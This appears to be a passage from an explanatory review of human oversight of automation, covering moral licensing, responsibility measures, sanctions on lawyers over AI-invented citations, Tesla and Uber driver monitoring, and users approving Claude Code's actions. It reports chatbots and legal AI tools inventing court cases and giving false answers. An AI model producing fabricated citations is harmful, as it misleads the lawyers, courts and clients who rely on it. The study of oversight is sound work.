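The result for participants who knew somebody was watching is uncertain because it rests on 11 effects from only 546 people, and the corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. Experiments with an observer may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to being watched.

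This research covers topics such as donations, cheating, hiring and the environment, so applying it to people who supervise AI is conjecture. The closest parallel to accepting a duty may be a handful of experiments in which people only said they intended to do something good. In Rotella and colleagues' analysis, these showed an average effect of 0.53, compared with 0.26 when people actually did something good. The larger effect would be worrying for pledges and "I agree" buttons, but it comes from only five effects and 553 people, and neither figure is adjusted for publication bias. Accepting a legal duty also earns a person less credit than volunteering, so it may give them less licence to relax.

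If observation matters, an employee whose manager watches them supervise an AI system may check more carefully because they expect to be judged. But once they have a reputation for care, they may feel freer to skip a check.

How people think about their past conduct may also affect whether they relax. According to the 2016 review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how their behaviour reflects their values. When they think concretely about what they have done, they are more likely to treat past good behaviour as permission to behave worse. By that reasoning, a screen showing "38 of 40 checks completed" could make people more lax than a reminder of why the checks matter. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it.

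### Shifting responsibility onto the machine

*Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that users may "feel licensed" to follow AI recommendations without scrutiny because they treat the AI as a kind of expert. The article does not test this claim. The effect it describes is a shift of responsibility, much like the diffusion that can occur when two people share a task. It isn't moral licensing, despite the word "licensed", because the users have done nothing good beforehand.

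The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* measured how responsible people felt. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared ten seconds later. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The AI left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

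Participants with only one available action felt less responsible afterwards than those with more. Having two, four or six made no reliable difference, so a single alternative seems to have been enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. Whether the one-action group shifted responsibility onto the AI is less clear. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but according to the results section, they differed significantly between the one-action and six-action groups.

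Feeling less responsible was reasonable in this case, because people with one available action had hardly any influence over the drone, and nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash. The one-action group also decided faster and more accurately, but the design largely guaranteed this, since their only option in the first nine videos was the right one.

The experiment does not show whether people who feel less responsible check less, because the one-action group had little to check. They could still reject the AI's choice, and did so in 22 of about 700 decisions, twice as often as any other group rejected all its options. These numbers are small, but they are not evidence that the group had stopped paying attention.

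An experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, comes closer to connecting felt responsibility with behaviour. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI system's opinion, and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw an explanation of how the car's features influenced that opinion. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Participants received no feedback, so they were unlikely to discover this.

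Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Those who assigned more responsibility to the AI switched to wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for participants' trust in it. They did not reliably switch to right answers more often. Because the AI's advice was worthless, relying on it more looks like a harmful kind of relaxation.

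However, participants may have assigned responsibility to the AI because they had followed its advice, rather than the other way around. They answered the questions about responsibility after finishing the task, including one about whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI. Someone who had followed the AI's advice several times could truthfully agree. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, which had no clear overall effect. Seeing them correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with both assigning responsibility to the AI and switching to wrong answers. With 200 people, either correlation could be due to chance.

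Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users that "Final decision authority remains with you" and asking them to justify any change of mind. They did not test either idea. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a stronger reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on checking. Asking for a justification seems more promising because it makes people do something when they are about to follow the advice, but it could discourage them from accepting good advice.

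Beliefs about machines also affect how people divide blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people stories about a human analyst working with an AI system. Participants who believed more strongly in perfect automation blamed the analyst less and the AI more. But like the mock jurors in the studies of doctors, they were judging somebody else's work and did not have to decide whether to check anything themselves.

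### Relying on a better machine

Sometimes checking less is the right response. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a measure of a person's causal responsibility, which is how much they contribute to decisions they make together with a machine.

The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

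H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If X is the user's decision and Y is the system's recommendation, then

causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about what the user will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. The score is 0 for a user who always follows the system, because the recommendation determines the decision, and 1 for a user whose decisions are unrelated to the recommendations.

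For example, suppose a system flags 50 of 100 factory items as defective, and an inspector rejects 45 of the flagged items and five of the others. The inspector rejects half the items, so H(X) is 1 bit. If we know whether the system flagged an item, we can predict the inspector's decision correctly 90% of the time, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits. The inspector's causal responsibility is therefore 47%. If the inspector disagreed with the system on only 1% of the items in each group, their responsibility would be 8%.

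This measure captures influence, whether good or bad, so an inspector who tossed a coin for every item would score 100%. It also doesn't show how hard anyone checked, so a low score doesn't prove that someone has relaxed. Suppose half the items are defective, and the inspector and the system are each right 99% of the time and make their errors independently. They will agree on about 98% of items, so even an inspector who never looks at the system's recommendations will score only 14%.

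Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared people's actual scores with the scores they would have earned by using the system as well as possible. Sixty students played factory inspectors, deciding which items, shown as rectangles on a screen, were defective. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of good items. The overlap was small for half the students, who could judge well by themselves, and large for the other half, who could not. Every student worked with both an accurate system, which was right 87% of the time, and a weaker one, which was right 69% of the time. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

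| Student's own ability | System | Best causal responsibility | Actual causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with low ability who used the accurate system made the largest error. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they contributed almost four times the ideal amount. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following every recommendation. The system alone made 87% correct decisions, while their performance with it corresponds to about 84% if they weighed both kinds of error equally.

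These students intervened too much, even though they felt less responsible with the accurate system. They rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with that system and 4.3 with the weaker one. People can feel that they contribute little and still override a machine too often, so how responsible they feel is a poor guide to what they do.

The experiment left out much of what makes people relax at work. The students had no other task, had to decide on every item, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Defects were also common, at 40% of items. Skitka's students, who had a second task and an aid that seldom failed, made the opposite mistake. Douer and Meyer also told their students to compare two systems, which may have encouraged them to test the recommendations.

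How much a user should rely on a system depends on its settings as well as its ability. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer included a system that was just as good at telling defective items from good ones but far more cautious. It flagged nearly every defective item, but also 65% of the good ones. It was right 99% of the time when it passed an item, but only 51% of the time when it flagged one. For a user with low ability, the best causal responsibility rises from 12% to 73%. A sensible user would relax when this system passes an item and look closely when it flags one. A rule that required equally careful checks of every item would waste effort on the items the system passed.

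An observer may not recognise when a user is relying on automation sensibly. For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer put 60 students in pairs, where one did an inspection task and the other watched. The two generally gave similar ratings of the user's responsibility. But users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations, while observers gave too little weight to the system's ability when they judged the user. In an earlier study of a factory control room, Douer and colleagues found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

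A manager who makes this mistake may treat sensible reliance as laziness, and employees who fear blame could then override the system needlessly. Douer and Meyer suggest showing users and managers how well the system and the person perform, along with the person's causal responsibility. From those figures, a manager could see when a system is much better than the person using it, but not whether an inspector who agreed with the system had looked at the item first.

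## Do penalties and enforced monitoring make people keep the duty?

An employer who can't tell whether an inspector looked at an item can still punish the inspector when a defective item gets through, or use a camera to monitor the inspector. The added effect of such enforcement is easiest to judge where the duty is already clear. For example, lawyers know they must not cite cases that don't exist, drivers of Level 2 cars have to watch the road, and companies pay the operators of self-driving test cars to watch it too.

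### Lawyers and invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates. A lawyer can usually spot an invented case within minutes by looking it up, so this duty is easy to carry out, unlike watching a reliable automated car for long periods.

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. A judge may punish a breach, but only as severely as needed to deter a repetition. The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, advised in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 that how closely lawyers must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task, but that they must review anything they submit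 to a court, including the citations.

What counts as "reasonable inquiry" is open to some argument. In January 2026 a federal court in California declined to punish a lawyer over a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a recent amendment to one US state's court rules is stricter, requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer who asks one AI tool to confirm another's citations has not necessarily checked them.

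Courts have imposed some heavy penalties:

- In New York, a federal judge ended a case against the side whose lawyer had filed false citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.
- In Oregon, a federal court imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.
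- In Ontario, a lawyer has to pay the professional regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) calls the highest such figure in Canada.
- In Ohio, the state's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases, though also for neglecting clients and other violations, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) records.

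Most penalties are much milder. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An early version lists 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026. Courts issued warnings in 21 of them, ordered somebody to pay in five and referred a lawyer to the bar in two. In 28 of the 50, the person who relied on the material had no lawyer and so had no law licence at risk.

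The duty can also fail when several lawyers share it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in one brief. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

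### What the count of cases can show

The database more than tripled in eleven months. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The latest total, from 23 November, is 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

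A New York judge punished two lawyers for citing cases made up by ChatGPT. It was the first widely publicised case of its kind, and in 2023 the software developer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in Willison (2025), *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that assumption naive. His change of view doesn't by itself show that sanctions don't work.

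But the count is weak evidence of how many lawyers check their citations, because the database leaves out those who do, including any who started after reading about the Oregon sanctions. AI use has also grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

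Suppose lawyers use AI for 1,000 filings in one year, and 50 of them (5%) contain an invented case that nobody checked. If they use it for 10,000 filings the next year and only 1% have this problem, the number of such filings doubles to 100, even though their share has fallen by four fifths.

Stricter enforcement can raise the count, because the database includes a filing only if a court responds to it. Judges who used to ignore strange citations may now write about them, and opposing lawyers have learned to check for them. The same caution applies to the British count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 cases by October, some of them only suspected.

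The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database held only 712 just before the year began. If the figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found more than 200 of those older decisions later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

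A real decline would not prove that sanctions work either. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If a chatbot invents cases half as often, the number of bad filings halves even if lawyers check no more than before. They might check less, as the model of care described earlier predicts for a more reliable machine.

The records offer some clues about who files invented cases. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. They may have had less time, no colleague to read the draft, or no subscription to a good legal database. But many US lawyers work alone or in small firms, so the analysis would need a comparison with the whole profession to show that these lawyers are more likely to file invented cases.

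Courts could measure the effect of penalties much better by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, because the sample, unlike the database, would include lawyers who met their duty. A program can do most of the checking by looking up whether each cited case exists. If some courts announced the checks a year before others, researchers could compare the share of filings with bad citations in the two groups.

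### How cars enforce the duty to watch

A car can respond to a lapse within seconds, rather than the months a court takes. Most Level 2 cars infer attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel, the touch of a hand, or a camera that follows the driver's head or eyes. If the car doesn't detect the required behaviour, it usually gives a reminder, then stronger warnings, and sometimes slows down, much as UN Regulation 171 requires. Some cars then impose a lockout, which stops the driver from switching the system back on for a set time or for the rest of the trip.

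Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to this sequence. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each person received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

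The car's Autopilot system measured turning force on the wheel and did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. Its reminders began with a small icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, it usually sounded a tone after about 15 seconds. At the last stage, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 98% of these ended at the first, silent stage.

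| Measure | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Average time for a driver with no hands on the wheel to put one back | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Drivers learned to avoid the tones and the lockout, but set off the first reminder 26% more often. Around these reminders, the share of time they spent on things unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" within it.

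This is what we would expect if drivers were responding to the penalty. The silent icon barely inconveniences a driver, while a lockout means steering for the rest of the trip. In a survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and measures such as lockouts far more unpleasant. The sequence discouraged long lapses by punishing them, but it barely penalized short ones.

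Shorter lapses may still be safer than long ones, so the enforcement could have helped overall. It's unclear from this study whether it did, because the researchers coded drivers' behaviour only in the seconds around reminders, not over whole trips. They also had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The estimated 64% fall in escalated reminders is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%).

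One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and, on three of those trips, tried to switch Autopilot back on after being locked out. Lockouts became rarer over the month, which suggests that even a stubborn driver can learn from them, but the evidence comes mostly from that one driver.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers were looking at the road and mirrors 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% of the time during it, because many of them looked at the display in the middle of the car to see what they had to do. In just over half of the cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel, as the rule required, but the driver wasn't turning the wheel enough for the sensor to register it.

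A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would avoid some of these false alarms and come closer to checking the actual duty, which is to watch the road. But drivers could still learn how long they may look away, as easily as they learn how long they may let go of the wheel. Mueller and colleagues suggest earlier and faster warnings, and a car that adapts to drivers who keep setting them off, but they acknowledge that this needs testing.

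Many cars enforce the duty less well. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many vehicles did not adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road or ready to take control, and many gave reminders too late or too gently. In another month-long study of three groups using Volvo's Pilot Assist, members of one group were distracted more than 30% of the time they used it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

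Effective reminders can keep people's eyes on the road, as they did in the Volvo test-track experiments described earlier, but more than a quarter of those drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had been watching a television show on a phone. The investigation by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a very clear duty to supervise the car.

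The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's training lasted three weeks and included dummies standing in for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Uber banned phone use in the car and listed it as grounds for dismissal. Arizona law also prohibited drivers from watching video.

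The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software did not predict her path correctly. At 45 mph, a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in roughly 65 metres. The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with one second left. An attentive person could therefore have acted. The operator also knew the route, having completed it 73 times with the car driving itself.

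Operators who broke the phone rule were much less likely to be dismissed than the threat implied. A camera filmed the operator on every trip, but Uber told investigators that managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the operator's videos before the crash. As a hypothetical example, if managers had watched one shift in 100 and dismissed half the offenders they caught, an operator who used a phone throughout a shift would have had a one in 200 chance of losing the job for it.

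Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second operator who rode in each car until the autumn of 2017. That person recorded unusual events on a laptop and helped keep watch. Having one person do both operators' jobs let Uber run more cars, but it removed the colleague most likely to notice the phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

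That prosecution came too late to affect what the operator did in 2018, but negligently killing someone could already lead to criminal charges. The crash shows that a clear duty, thorough training and serious potential penalties, even combined, can fail to keep a capable operator off their phone, though one crash cannot show how many other operators the rules did keep off theirs.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also made operators acknowledge the phone policy in a separate document, which was the smallest of these changes because they already knew the rule.

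### Users who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that acts on its user's behalf, for example by editing files or running commands. Some agents ask for permission before each action, which gives users a specific duty at a specific moment and leaves a record of every answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these permission requests. The company suspects that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

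Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

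The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. The test may also exaggerate how careless people are at work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where no dangerous command could damage their own projects.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user, was given the same commands and blocked 937 of them (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers had stopped six. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a reason to favour fewer interruptions, but the difference between the testers and the automated check is far too large for modest flaws in the study to explain.

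Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have created rules that approve some commands automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

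Earlier data show how supervision changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of them. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

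Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the two figures don't prove it. An agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more opportunity to interrupt, and people interrupt for many reasons. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier.

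Whatever users do, the contracts leave much of the responsibility with them. OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. That duty suits a draft letter, which has no effect until somebody sends it, better than an agent, whose pre-approved commands take effect before anyone can evaluate them. "Where appropriate" also leaves users to decide which of several hundred commands to review. Few could decide well if they reject only one dangerous command in seven when asked about it directly.

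### What a sensor or a log can't detect

A car can detect force on the steering wheel and a program can record a click, but neither is evidence that the person understood the situation. Drivers in the Tesla study, for example, sometimes silenced a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee.

Lawyers can also appear to fulfill a duty without actually doing so. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling of November 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*. A lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the cases he had cited. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. His firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm received no penalty.

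The cases in that brief were real, so a program that checks only whether citations exist would have passed them. Such a program would have caught the errors of lawyers for a US campaign group. After a court caught them citing invented cases, they filed a corrected brief that contained more of them, as Masnick (2026) reports. By then they should have been well aware of the duty and the risk.

Enforcement is more informative when it requires something people can't easily produce without understanding. In Anthropic's study, for example, testers had to recognise that a planted command was dangerous in order to refuse it. An employer could plant such commands regularly, much as Yin and colleagues propose for other work, and tell users which ones they missed.

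What people have to judge also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind rather than an error the user caught. Still, users can assess a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do, while a single command may be hard to understand without the 50 before it. Courts could likewise require lawyers to state in a sentence what each cited case decided and give the page where the judge can check it. A chatbot could write those sentences too, but a judge could quickly compare them with the cited pages.

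## Who should carry the duty when users cannot meet it?

Better checks can expose a lawyer who never opened a case, but they don't help users who try to meet their duty and can't. Someone who has watched a nearly perfect machine for an hour will probably miss some of its failures, no matter how clear the duty or heavy the penalty. A legislature can still hold that person responsible, or shift some or all of the responsibility to the company that built the machine or the organisation that deployed it. The choice determines who pays for an accident and who has the most reason to prevent the next one.

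### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident they had only limited control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

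Elish also criticises how regulators certify aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned. The UN rule for Level 3 cars is similar. A car that gives ten seconds' warning complies, even if its driver needs longer to understand the traffic.

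Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident. Her article is about how the public, mainly in the United States, assigns blame, not how courts assign liability.

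She expects self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones too, and discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. The local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. But the operator had been watching a television show and had time to stop, so there was some basis for blaming the operator, even though that explanation was incomplete.

Researchers could test Elish's theory by describing the same accident to different groups and varying only how long the operator had to react. If people blamed an operator who had one second far less than an operator who had 30, the theory would look weaker. However, Douer and Meyer's finding that observers give too little weight to the system's ability favors the theory.

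### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to rules that require officials to oversee algorithms because most research suggests people cannot do it reliably. Green also argues that these rules do harm by making flawed systems seem safe to adopt and reducing the pressure on the vendors and policymakers behind them. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review their case.

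A reviewer who catches some errors can make things worse if the agency becomes less careful because the reviewer is there. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a year and a reviewer catches 20, so 80 get through. If the agency then feels safe enough to choose a cheaper system that makes 130 errors, the reviewer, still catching one in five, catches 26 and 104 get through.

An agency could test its reviewers by planting errors. To be 95% confident that they catch more than 80% of errors, it would need them to catch 14 planted errors out of 14. To be equally confident that they catch more than 95%, it would need them to catch 59 out of 59. Anthropic's testers, who refused about one dangerous command in seven, would fail either standard. The agency would also have to count how often its reviewers reject good outputs.

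*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on AI tools that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether users can detect failures after repeated exposure. A test on the first day of training would probably overestimate their ability.

Defenders of user duties have three replies. The first is that imperfect care is better than none. A reviewer who catches only one error in five may still be worth having if the errors are serious and the agency doesn't weaken its other safeguards. An agency could test this by dropping the duty in some randomly chosen offices. If no more errors got through there than elsewhere, the duty was not helping reviewers catch errors.

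Another reply is that victims need someone to hold to account. Unlike a program, an official can explain a decision, apologise for it and lose a job over it. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable, but she objects that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, when the designers and managers are human too. This reply therefore supports naming a responsible person, but that person could be the manager who bought the system.

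The third reply is that some decisions should stay in human hands even if people make more mistakes. The EU AI Act mentions over-reliance on AI but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that this omission could reflect a choice to put human autonomy first and accept occasional human error. Error rates alone cannot refute this view, because it is about who should decide. But it would be hard to defend if the human wasn't really deciding, for example if officials kept following an algorithm's recommendations after researchers had secretly reversed them.

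If ordinary officials with normal workloads caught most planted errors and rejected few good outputs in a test, Green's first objection would not apply to that kind of work. His second would still apply to agencies that hadn't run the test.

### Dividing the duty among maker, organisation and user

The EU AI Act explicitly requires only the provider of a system, not the deployer that uses it, to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find that this division doesn't match the known causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls many of the other factors. The table sorts some of the causes they list by who can do most about them, and adds examples of duties that would fit.

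| Cause of automation bias | Who can do most about it | Example of a matching duty |
|---|---|---|
| How the screen presents the output | Provider | Show the evidence before the recommendation |
| Missing or vague information about errors | Provider | State which cases the system often gets wrong |
| Heavy workload | Deployer | Limit how many cases each person reviews per hour |
| Poor training | Deployer | Let staff practise on planted errors |
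| Tiredness | Deployer and user | Schedule breaks, and take them |
| Lack of conscientiousness | User, and deployer when choosing staff | Open the file before approving the output |

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the Act should demand measures that reduce automation bias, and that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control. They think the deployer's duty to assign people with the necessary competence, training and support can already be read this way. They also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

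Under the present division, a provider that fears a fine for automation bias could also design its system to make people doubt the output too much. When people then reject good recommendations, this harms the deployer and the applicants who miss out on jobs they should have got, rather than the provider.

Enforcement would be difficult under either division, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. A recruiter who accepted a poor ranking may simply have agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the times recorded for each decision. A log of 200 approvals made three seconds apart would be strong evidence that nobody was reading, though a court might also ask who had set the recruiter's quota.

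A person who reviews cases one at a time can't see some errors. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A recruiter reading individual applications would not see that shortfall.

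Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports in real time, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. This gives each person a duty that matches the information they have. But each may leave the checking to someone else, as the two overseers in the earlier hiring example could. If organisations with several layers missed more planted errors than those with one well-equipped reviewer, that would be a good reason to give the duty to one person.

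### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

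According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee testified that he had understood it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs. He was also able to do that job, since he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, much as the Volvo drivers on the test track expected their cars to avoid the obstacle.

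The car had enforced the duty before, with little effect. In the three months McGee owned it, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. An expert for the victims said that Tesla could have disabled automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts, a limit McGee would have reached early.

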